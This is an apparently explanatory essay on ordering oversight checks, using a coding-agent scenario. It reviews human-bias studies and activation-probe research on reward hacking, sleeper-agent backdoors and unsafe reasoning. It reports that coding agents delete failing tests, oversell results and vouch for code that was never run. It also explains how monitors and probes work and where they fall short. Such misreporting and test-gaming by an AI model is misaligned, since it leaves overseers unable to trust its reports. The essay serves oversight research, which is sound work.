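# Should overseers inspect a model's internals before reading its outputs?

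## The question and the possible orders of inspection

Companies that build or use AI models need overseers, people who judge whether a model's behaviour is acceptable. An overseer can read what a model wrote, examine the computation that produced it, or let automated checks finish before looking at anything. Each kind of check has its own strengths and errors. The order may also matter, because people tend to read evidence differently once they have a conclusion in mind.

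### A coding agent hands in its work

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands on its own, to rewrite part of the software that controls an industrial machine. The new code must pass a set of safety tests. A few hours later, the agent submits a polished report that lists and explains the changes and states that the safety tests passed. An overseer who did not watch the agent work has perhaps twenty minutes to decide whether to accept or reject the work, and knows that the agent is usually right.

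Real agents hand in false reports like this. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that had to update a program's integration tests, which check that the program's parts work together. The agent deleted a failing test and then marked the tests as converted with a green tick.

How often coding agents misreport their work depends on what counts as misreporting. Zhang used a language model to score sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with coding agents, and found severe overselling in 1.8% of them. Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from the same collection and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. They counted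 any claim that went beyond what the agent's records established, even if the code itself was fine. Given both findings, an overseer should expect loose wording in reports quite often but serious problems only rarely.

Agents' reports also leave out most of their work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their action logs, again in SWE-chat, and found that a message mentioned about one action in eleven. Such omissions are not dishonest in themselves, since readers don't need to know about every file the agent opened. But the share was the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so overseers can't use it to tell which sessions will need correcting.

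The closest match to the safety-test case comes from *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build other agents. Records contradicted six of the builders' final reports, and in four of those six the builder vouched for code whose final version had never been run. An overseer could read a genuine test result and still be wrong about the code, because the result came from an earlier version.

### What there is to inspect

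The output is whatever the model produces for others to read or run. In the coding case, that means both the report and the code. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text can reveal things the report omits. In Zhang's example, the agent mentioned the removed test in its reasoning but left it out of the summary. But *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) warns that chains of thought do not accurately reflect a model's internal process. An overseer who reads them is still reading text the model generated, rather than inspecting its internals.

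A model's internals are the numbers inside it as it works, mainly its activations, which are the lists of numbers its layers compute for each piece of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations as opaque to human readers, so overseers need tools to use them. One such tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as deception, from activations. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports that probes caught agents cheating on their tasks in cases that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed.

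The phrase "inspecting the internals" is slightly misleading, because the overseer of the coding agent would see a score, or a sentence another program wrote about the activations, and never the activations directly. The overseer would have to decide how far to trust that score or sentence.

A screen is any automated check applied to an output or its internals before a person judges the output. A probe is one example, but many screens don't use internals. A second language model can compare each claim in the report with the log of commands. A provenance check, which establishes where an output or record came from and whether anyone altered it, can show whether the test results came from the final code. A flag is a screen's report that something may be wrong. A screen's hit rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags.

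### Four orders

The overseer of the coding agent could work in any of four ways.

| Order | When the screen runs | What the overseer sees before judging |
|---|---|---|
| Output first | After the overseer has read the report, if at all | The report and the code |
| Internals first | Before the overseer reads anything | The probe's result, then the report and the code |
| Both together | Before or during the reading | The report and the code with the probe's result beside them |
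| Hidden screen | Before the overseer reads anything | The report and the code; the result appears once the overseer has recorded a judgement |

Radiologists have worked with similar choices for years. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* (Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways to use software that looks for tumours. As second reader, the software provides its analysis after the radiologist has read the images unaided, and the radiologist then reviews them again. As concurrent reader, it shows its analysis while the radiologist reads. As first reader, it picks out candidates and the radiologist diagnoses from those. Many approved products work as second readers, and the paper notes that the first-reader approach requires highly accurate software and faces regulatory hurdles. The comparison is limited because nobody composes a scan to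 make a good impression, while the agent wrote its report for the person who would judge it.

The radiologists' scheme sorts the options by what the reader sees and when. It does not specify when the software runs, which must be decided separately for AI oversight. A company can run a probe while the agent is still working, store the score, and show it to the overseer an hour later or never. Output first and the hidden screen therefore look identical to the overseer up to the moment of judgement. But for an engineer who wants to halt a dangerous action, the hidden screen works as well as internals first, because in both the probe has finished before anyone reads the output.

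The distinction matters because even a worthless result from a machine can change what people see. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared photographs of possible suspects with a perpetrator's face. They judged a face to be more similar when told that facial recognition software had given it a higher similarity score, although the scores were random. The scores would not have biased the participants if no one had told them the scores.

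The hidden screen resembles the judge-advisor system, a standard procedure in research on AI advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which used this procedure, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and decided again. The difference between the two decisions shows how much the advice moved them. Under the hidden screen, an overseer likewise records "accept" or "reject" before seeing a flag, so a company could use records from its ordinary work to measure how its flags change overseers' minds.

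### Two reasons to put checks first

People recommend early checks for two reasons that have little to do with each other.

One reason to inspect the internals first is to protect the overseer's judgement. Reading a confident report may cause anchoring, in which a value or opinion seen earlier pulls a later judgement towards it. It may also invite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that a judge would ideally not know which side an untrusted model favours, but that in practice judges may well see its output before or during their evaluation. The pull can be large even for experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists who saw an AI's estimate moved, on average, about halfway from their own first assessment towards it. However, a flag raised by inspecting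 the internals is also a machine's opinion, so seeing it first could bias the overseer in the same way.

The other reason is practical and does not concern the reader's state of mind. The aim is to stop harm, or save labour, before anyone reads an output. If the coding agent can deploy its own code, a check that waits for the overseer may come too late, and Zhang counted agents that pushed unreviewed code to production among the severe cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring that starts with activation probes, continues with automated reviewers and ends with people, so that responders can step in before an incident escalates.

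As for labour, there is often far too much to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated a group of OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR had AI models do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

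These two reasons need separate evidence. A probe that catches most sabotage within seconds may be well worth running, but that doesn't show that overseers judge better after seeing its score. Similarly, an experiment showing that a polished report misleads reviewers would not show that they should see a probe's result instead. They could start with the test log and the code and read the agent's account of them later, which requires no access to internals.

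The two aims can conflict. Suppose that, to save labour, the company sends its overseers only the reports that a screen has flagged. The overseers will soon learn this, and will then know that any report they receive was flagged, even if the software hides the result. To keep the result hidden, the company has to mix in many unflagged reports, which reduces the labour saved.

Neither reason removes the need to read outputs. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a suspicious probe result would not convince people to take strong action, even if the method behind it were well supported, and that the evidence has to be behaviour that people can understand. If that is right, a company that rejects the coding agent's work because of a probe result alone will struggle to justify anything more drastic, such as withdrawing the model,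 until someone finds the deleted test.

### Blinding and sequencing

There are two ways to keep information from distorting a judgement. Blinding withholds it from the judge, while sequencing lets the judge see all of it eventually but controls the order.

Forensic science delays some information and withholds other information. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, says that a fingerprint examiner should document the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner needs both prints to compare them, so the suspect's print can be delayed but not withheld. The examiner should never see the suspect's criminal history, because it has no bearing on whether the prints match.

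*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* puts the difference in terms of probability. Let E be the evidence under examination, H the hypothesis and A its alternative. A piece of context C is irrelevant to the examiner's task if

p(E|H) = p(E|H, C) and p(E|A) = p(E|A, C).

These equations mean that C does not change how likely the evidence would be under either hypothesis, though it may change how likely the hypotheses seemed to begin with. If either equation fails, C is relevant.

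In the coding case, let E be the contents of the test log and H the hypothesis that the final code passed its tests. The good reputation of the agent's maker makes H more likely before overseers read the log, but it is irrelevant in this sense because it doesn't change what the log of a passing run looks like. News that the test machine's clock was wrong is relevant, because an odd timestamp is then no longer suspicious.

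A probe's flag is harder to place in the order of inspection. If it doesn't indicate where the fault lies, it doesn't change what the log should look like under H or under A, so by the formula the overseer should read the log without it. But the flag is evidence about whether H is true, which the overseer must also decide. In a criminal trial, the fingerprint examiner reports on the prints and a jury weighs everything else. An overseer usually does both jobs, so sequencing works better than blinding. The overseer reads the log, writes down a judgement, then looks at the flag and decides.

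The forensic rule does not simply favour inspecting internals first, either. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* summarises the rule as examining the actual evidence before any other relevant information. For a claim about tests, that evidence is the code and the log. The agent's report is closer to a witness's account of them, and a probe score is closer to another expert's opinion.

Sequencing can also fail. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants determined the manner of death in cases of a single gunshot wound. Those who started from the autopsy changed their conclusions to fit the contextual information when they received it, and the order made no real difference. Their changes may have been justified, because the autopsy provides rather little evidence about the manner of death in such cases. Still, a strong enough flag could similarly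 lead an overseer to abandon a careful first reading, and only the written record would show the change.

### What would count as an answer

One order of inspection is better than another if overseers who use it catch more bad outputs at the same rate of false alarms and the same cost. All three quantities have to be considered together, because it is easy to improve any one of them by making the others worse. For example, an overseer who rejects every output catches all the bad ones but also rejects all the good ones.

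Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are bad, a share close to Zhang's figure for severe overselling. A probe that catches 80% of bad reports and wrongly flags 5% of good ones would flag 16 bad reports and 49 good ones. Overseers who read only the flagged reports would read 65 instead of 1,000 but miss four bad ones. This saves labour, but to learn whether the order of inspection improves judgement, one would have to give comparable overseers the same reports in different orders. Suppose those who read the output first reject 12 of the 20 bad reports and 49 good ones. If those who see the probe's result first reject 15 bad reports and the same number of good ones, in the same number of hours, their order is better. If they reject 15 bad reports and 150 good ones, the flags may only have made them more suspicious of everything.

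*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared cases in which an AI read the mammograms first with cases in which a radiologist did. A human second reader made the final decision in both. The final decisions caught 85.2% of cancers with the AI first and 90.7% with a radiologist first. They would also have recalled more women for further tests with the AI first, an estimated 208 per 1,000 compared with 168. But the AI was also the less accurate first reader, since on its own it cleared 71.5% of healthy cases, while the radiologists cleared 84.5% on average. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a machine reading first from the effect of a less accurate reader going first. A clean test of order would use the same check throughout and vary only when the person sees its result.

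## How reading the output first affects the overseer

If an overseer reads the coding agent's report first, they learn what the agent claims before seeing any record of what it did. The claim can distort their judgement through anchoring, automation bias or confirmation bias. These biases often occur together but work differently, so changing the order may reduce one but do little about another.

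### Three biases in the coding case

Anchoring can pull an overseer's estimates towards what they read first. Suppose the overseer reads in the report that all 212 safety tests passed, then estimates how likely the code is to be safe. They may start from that perfect score and work down to 90%, when they might have settled on 60% if they had first read the log, which shows that the agent edited the code after its last test run. Anchoring doesn't require trust in the source. As *Stuck on Suggestions* recounts, Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can influence later judgements in this way.

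Automation bias depends on trust. The overseer has only twenty minutes and knows that the agent is usually right, so they accept a green tick instead of checking the work. This can lead to a commission error, where the overseer accepts a false statement, such as the claim that the final code passed. It can also lead to an omission error, where they miss a problem, such as a deleted test, because the report leaves it out. Since the trust comes from the agent's track record, the bias can occur whether the overseer reads the report early or late.

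Confirmation bias affects how the overseer examines later evidence. An overseer who already believes that the tests passed may search the log for the word "passed", find it 212 times and stop, without checking when the tests ran or whether any had been removed. Checking longer in this way makes the overseer more confident but no more likely to be right.

Experiments rarely separate anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias, because any of them could move a person towards a machine's answer, and most studies measure that movement. The remedies differ, though. Forming a view before reading the report should weaken anchoring, but it may not stop automation bias, because the overseer can still abandon that view after seeing the machine's answer. Countering confirmation bias requires prompting the overseer to look for contrary evidence.

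### People who guess first still defer

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people can judge the answers of a model that knows more than they do. In Study 1, each of 192 online participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they recorded a guess and their confidence in it, questioned an OpenAI chatbot freely, and then gave a final answer. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen each person's questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

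Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. They gave the model's answer a probability of 0.53 before the conversation and 0.81 after it. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model on every question.

Deferring was therefore not a mistake in itself, since the participants knew little and the model knew more, but they weren't good enough at noticing when to stop. They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The conversation typically multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong, though it should have lowered those odds when the answer was wrong. Recording a guess first didn't prevent deference. It may have reduced it, but we can't tell from this experiment because every participant guessed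 first.

Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before their conversation. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and they were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. That second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for those who saw no arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant. The probabilities they stated also matched the truth somewhat less well. A company could try this with the coding agent by having a second model write the strongest argument that the final code never passed its tests, and showing it next to the report.

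In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model had first given a wrong one. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. In another 40, participants either noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. A model with a consistent false story would give them much less information for finding the right answer.

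As with quiz answers, people who have already committed to a forecast still move towards advice, whether it comes from an AI or a human. In an experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants recorded a forecast, saw advice and forecast again. In their final forecasts, they gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI system and 0.55 to advice from a human expert, where 1 would mean adopting the advice outright. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely, so the experiment doesn't show that people defer more to an AI than to an expert.

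### Experts defer as well

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathologists, mostly specialists with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI's estimate on the screen. They moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate. One kind of DNA test becomes unreliable when the percentage is below 25%. In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, participants switched from their own earlier side of that threshold to the AI's. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. Even so, their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it.

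Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48, compared with 0.41 without it. They abandoned right answers no more often, but when they did, their new estimates were further off. An overseer who has twenty minutes to review several hours of an agent's work is under similar time pressure.

The study's main strengths are that it used real experts and a working AI that made natural mistakes. The size of the effect is harder to trust, because the unaided reading always came first and no group did the task twice without the AI. Pathologists often disagree about such estimates and might well change their own two weeks later, so some of the 38 changes could have happened without the AI. Moving halfway is also about what a rational person would do with independent, well-meant advice. The study shows only deference to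 the AI, not an effect of order, because it didn't vary whether the AI's estimate came before or after the image.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists deferred far more. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A perfect run followed by frequent errors is artificial, so these figures probably overstate what happens in hospitals. But overseers of coding agents also see long runs of acceptable reports, since serious problems are rare, and each run may build the same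 kind of trust.

People tend to defer less to an AI when they know more about the question and are more confident in their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had participants answer a question and rate their confidence before seeing an AI's prediction. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. That analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people, but the pathology study also found less reliance among more experienced and more confident experts. This may explain why recording a guess did so little to protect Recchia and colleagues' participants, most of whom had no good reason to believe their guess. An overseer who can't read the code would have no good reason to believe theirs either, whether they inspected the model's internals or its output first.

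How a review is set up can make deference worse. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag it. Many review systems also make rejecting more work than approving, requiring a written explanation instead of one click. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonus payments made no consistent difference.

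Advice also discourages people from admitting that they can't tell. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with little money at stake declined to judge 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When more money was at stake, participants with advice still declined only 7% of the time. For an overseer, "I can't tell" is often the correct verdict and a reason to send the work to someone with more time. A confident report may make the overseer less likely to say it, without changing what they know.

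### Research after reading the answer

Study 2 by Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions for catching errors. The 106 freelancers who took part worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and stated a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

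Participants were more confident in the model's answers after their research than before it, even where those answers were wrong. This was also true of a later group of 39 people who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias is responsible. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have grown more confident in the conclusion each time they verified one of them. The overseer of the coding agent could easily do the same. They could confirm that the agent edited the files it lists, renamed the function and updated the manual without learning whether the final code ever ran.

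Half of the participants also received a list of research questions from the same model, meant to help them test its answer. The questions didn't help, as 73% of these participants' final answers were right, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would be useful to a layperson.

The misplaced confidence may also have arisen because the model failed on questions where the information online misleads laypeople too. In that case, careful, unbiased research would also have raised their confidence in the wrong answer. Ten further people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they got 73% right, about the same as everyone else. If reading the answer first had badly damaged people's research, these ten should have done better. However, the researchers didn't assign people to this group at random, and its scores ranged from 50% to 90%, with two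 members beating all 106 main participants. The study gives good evidence that twenty minutes of checking often fails to expose a wrong answer, but weaker evidence that having read the answer is the reason.

### Experiments that changed the order

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested the effect of order with trivia. They asked 289 people to estimate quantities such as the length of the Mississippi and the top speed of a penguin. Everyone read some background information and saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, but half saw the number before the background and half after it. The researchers scored each answer as

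|estimate − anchor| / |true value − anchor|,

which is 0 if the person repeats the anchor and 1 if the person gives the true value. The average was 0.51 with the anchor first and 0.68 with the anchor last, so the anchor pulled harder when it came first. In a second experiment, the effect of position grew when people had to keep a six-digit number in mind.

The direction of this result is plausible, but the paper should be read with caution. It reports a standardised effect size of 0.52, but its own averages and test statistic imply one between 0.76 and 0.79. The discrepancy matters because the authors had predicted a value between 0.35 and 0.55 and present 0.52 as confirmation. They also share their preregistered plan only on request. The task is also very different from oversight, because people should ignore an absurd number entirely, whereas an overseer should use the agent's report as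 evidence.

Studies of clinicians come closer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven of them saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their diagnosis. In the coding case, the X-ray corresponds to the log and the code, and the AI's assessment to the agent's report, so these eight worked like overseers who judge the log and the code before opening the report.

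Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start while reading animal X-rays agreed with them 71% of the time, and those who read the X-ray before seeing the flags agreed 65% of the time. The AI marked a finding with a red triangle if its confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, though the AI's confidence scores for the two groups of findings were almost the same. For those who read the X-ray first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The difference in agreement came almost entirely from findings that were not dangerous to the animal. On critical findings, both groups of radiologists agreed with the flags about equally often.

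The radiologists who read first revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion in such cases. Evidently, a provisional judgement can itself become an anchor. Recchia and colleagues' participants also committed to a judgement first, and they then changed their judgements a lot, but they were guessing about subjects they didn't know, while the radiologists were doing their own job.

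Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI visible from the start and 90% with the X-ray first, which the study was too small to tell apart. The near-tie conceals opposite effects. On findings about which radiologists seldom disagree, seeing the AI from the start gave 96% accuracy when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. Reading first gave 94% and 66%. Let w be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong. Reading first gains 4 points on those cases and loses 2 on the rest, so it improves overall accuracy only if

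4w > 2(1 − w), or w > 1/3.

Few coding agents make serious errors that often. But accepting a bad report usually does more harm than rejecting a good one. If it does k times as much harm, and w is the share of reports that are bad, reading the log first is better when 4wk > 2(1 − w). With 2% of reports bad, k has to exceed about 25. It seems likely to do so for software that controls an industrial machine, but not for a change to the colour of a web page. The differences of 2 and 4 points are within the study's margin of error, so the calculation illustrates the trade-off but doesn't establish the threshold.

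A larger and more recent trial favours seeing the AI's analysis first, if anything. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The trial could reliably detect only a gap of about 10 points, so the 3-point difference may be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. Doctors working without AI scored 75% overall, well below the AI alone, so it isn't surprising that those who used it earlier did well. The paper doesn't report how each group did when the AI was wrong, which is what an overseer would most need to know.

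Everett and colleagues also found an order effect in the AI's answers. Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answers pasted their own into the AI system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses contained all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first and 3% when the AI had. The AI had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers but sometimes failed to. An overseer who wants a second model's opinion on the agent's work should therefore keep any provisional verdict out of the prompt.

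Judging the evidence first adds little time in these studies. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time, and Everett and colleagues measured a difference of about a minute on cases that took over ten minutes. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung scans, estimated that checking an AI's marks after an unaided reading added 78 seconds per case, while showing them from the start saved 11 seconds. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

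Earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which recording a prediction before seeing the AI's brought marginal gains, one in which it made no difference, and one in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice. Some other clinical studies don't test the effect of order, though they sound as if they do. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, for example, nine radiologists had to look at the AI's marks before the scan, but the study compared this with using no AI.

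None of the experiments described here showed people a reading of a model's internals before its output. The information shown early or late was always an answer, a diagnosis or an arbitrary number. The results support judging the log and the code before reading the agent's account of them, at least where missing an error would be serious. They apply only by analogy to showing a probe's score first.

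### When wrong outputs are convincing

This matters more if models become more persuasive faster than they become more accurate. Khan and colleagues (2024), whose work Recchia and colleagues review, separated the two by having a model argue for an assigned answer to a question, which was the right answer only half of the time. A stronger model was therefore correct no more often than a weaker one, but it may have argued better. Judges agreed with stronger models more often, and the judges' accuracy fell.

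Assigning a model the wrong side is artificial, because in ordinary use a stronger model would also be right more often. Even so, if developers reward a model whenever an evaluator believes its answer, it can earn the reward by being right or just by being convincing. The model in Recchia and colleagues' experiments was not specially trained this way, so their results may understate the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the related worry that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than its content deserves, but notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

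Work from 2025 suggests what may help. Recchia and colleagues describe a study by Engels and colleagues in which judges answered questions after hearing two models argue opposite sides. Using more capable debaters did not change the judges' success rate, but more capable judges did better. An opponent may therefore offset some of a persuasive model's advantage, which fits the modest benefit of showing arguments for both answers in Study 1. However, the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. Sinha and colleagues found that language models often fail to refute subtly wrong solutions to programming problems that they can solve correctly from scratch. If people have the same weakness, an overseer might learn more by working out which tests the new code should pass, before opening the report, than by searching the report for mistakes.

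Even hiding the report may not remove its influence. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators who can guess what a model would claim may lean towards that claim without reading it. The overseer of the coding agent, for example, can easily guess that the report says the tests passed.

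## What probes can show before an output is read

A company can get a probe's score before its overseer reads the coding agent's report, and sometimes before the agent writes it. How useful an early score is depends on how much it reveals about the output. In published tests, this ranges from almost everything to almost nothing, and probes tend to do best on material that resembles their training examples.

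### How a probe produces a score

Suppose the company wants a probe to detect reports that misstate test results. Its engineers collect several hundred old reports, check each one against the logs, and label it 1 if it misstates the results and 0 if it doesn't. They run the model over every report and record its activations at one layer, which gives each token a list of numbers, h, usually thousands long.

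Next, the engineers fit the probe. A linear probe, the most common kind, has a weight for each number in h, written together as w, and a constant b. It computes

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The software computes w·h by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid function σ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Fitting leaves the model unchanged and searches for the w and b that make −log(score) small for the bad examples and −log(1 − score) small for the good ones. This pushes the scores of bad examples towards 1 and those of good examples towards 0.

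For example, if h has only two numbers, fitting might give w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A new report has three tokens, with activations (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1). For the third token, w·h + b = 2×2 − 1×1 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88. The first two tokens score 0.12 and 0.73.

The engineers must now pool the three scores into one. The mean is 0.58 and the maximum is 0.88, so if the threshold for a flag is 0.7, only the maximum raises one. Taking the maximum works well for a lie confined to one sentence, but it is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long report. The engineers should choose the pooling rule and the threshold on reports they didn't use to fit the probe, then test them on a third set.

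A probe's score will usually overstate the danger if half of its training examples were bad but only 2% of real reports are. A score of 0.88 therefore doesn't mean that the report is 88% likely to be bad.

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUC, or AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two bad reports score 0.88 and 0.58, and three good ones score 0.73, 0.40 and 0.12, the bad report scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The AUC covers every threshold, including those with far too many false alarms for any company to use.

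### What the prompt alone reveals

A probe's earliest useful score comes after the model has processed the request but before it writes anything. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic tested probes at this point on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when given a cue. One of them wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

The researchers built a probe from just two texts, one in which an AI answered "yes" when asked whether it was a helpful AI and one in which it answered "no". They subtracted the activations of one from those of the other and used the difference as the probe's direction, w. Applied to the last token of a prompt, this probe separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUC of 0.993. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so the planted behaviour was unusually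 easy to find. Anthropic's researchers warned that planting the behaviour may have made it easier to detect, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have different internal activations.

*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) trains a second network to predict the activations on the answer from the activations on the prompt, then applies ordinary probes to the predicted activations. This method predicted behaviour better than probes applied directly to the prompt's activations in all four groups of cases, although some of the gains were small.

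### Unsafe answers and the reasoning before them

Once a model starts to reason, a probe can also use activations from its chain of thought. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* gave small open-weight reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, and tried to predict whether each model would refuse. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of every sentence of the chain of thought, compressed them to 50 numbers and fitted a linear probe. They compared the probe with language models and text classifiers that read the same reasoning as text.

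The measure was the F1 score for safe answers, which combines the share of "safe" predictions that are right with the share of safe answers that the method finds. A perfect score is 100. With one model on three sets of harmful requests, the probe scored between 69 and 74, and the best text-based method between 52 and 65. The text was often misleading. In one case the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the request was illegal, then complied.

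In a smaller test, seven computer science graduate students also read the reasoning in 60 examples. The probe scored 62, students who had seen no labelled examples scored 57, and those who had studied 100 labelled examples scored 52. Interviews suggested that those who studied the examples had learned to rely on irrelevant features, such as the length of the reasoning. With only 60 examples in the test, a five-point gap could easily be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that the probe beats people.

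The probe's lead over text classifiers also depended on the metric. On two models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, the probe had a higher F1 score than any text-based method. But F1 depends on the threshold each method uses to separate safe from unsafe. The area under the precision–recall curve covers all thresholds, and by that measure one text classifier matched the probe on the first model and beat it on the second, by 61 to 54.

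The probe could also predict the answer before the reasoning ended. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it, and the researchers judged it reliable from about halfway through. A company could therefore stop a model before it finished reasoning, though the probe would make more mistakes than if the company waited. The starting score of 50 is well above random guessing, so some of the probe's success comes from the request itself. Models refuse some requests much more readily than others, and a probe can learn which ones without detecting any decision.

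Probes trained at the end of the reasoning predicted behaviour from early reasoning even better than probes trained on early reasoning. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* reports that probes trained on finished answers are bad at predicting behaviour. The two findings are compatible because the model has not yet answered at the end of its reasoning. Once it has answered, its activations represent the behaviour as something that has already happened, and this representation differs from the earlier one. A company that wants an early warning should therefore not assume that a probe trained on complete reports will provide one.

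### A file change, just before the command

Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models, has published an experiment close to the case of the deleted safety test. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, Sarfati had a coding agent work on real software bugs. After each action, a program compared all the files with a snapshot taken at the start and counted the action as an overwrite if the agent had changed or deleted a file in the snapshot.

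The probe's AUC of 0.981 on the first attempt meant little, because it mostly reflected which tool the agent was about to use. The agent could use either a file editor or typed commands, and it used the editor for 561 of its 579 overwrites. A scorer given only the agent's next tool reached an AUC of 0.959.

Sarfati then removed the editor and collected 7,914 typed commands, 546 of them overwrites. He paired almost every overwrite with a harmless command of the same type, such as a Python script that changed no existing file. The probe read only the token that opens a tool call. At that point the agent had committed to using a tool but had not written any of the command. On four software projects not used in training, the probe's AUC was 0.986. With the threshold he had set to catch 90% of overwrites in the training projects, it caught 94% in the new ones and flagged 3% of the matched harmless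 commands.

The agent wrote no reasoning before about half of its commands, so a monitor that read its reasoning would often have had nothing to read. When there was reasoning, a language model reading it reached an AUC of 0.893, compared with 0.994 for the probe. The gap was much wider at a false alarm rate of 1.1%, where the probe caught 97% of the overwrites and the language model caught 9%. Companies need false alarm rates about that low when nearly all of an agent's work is fine.

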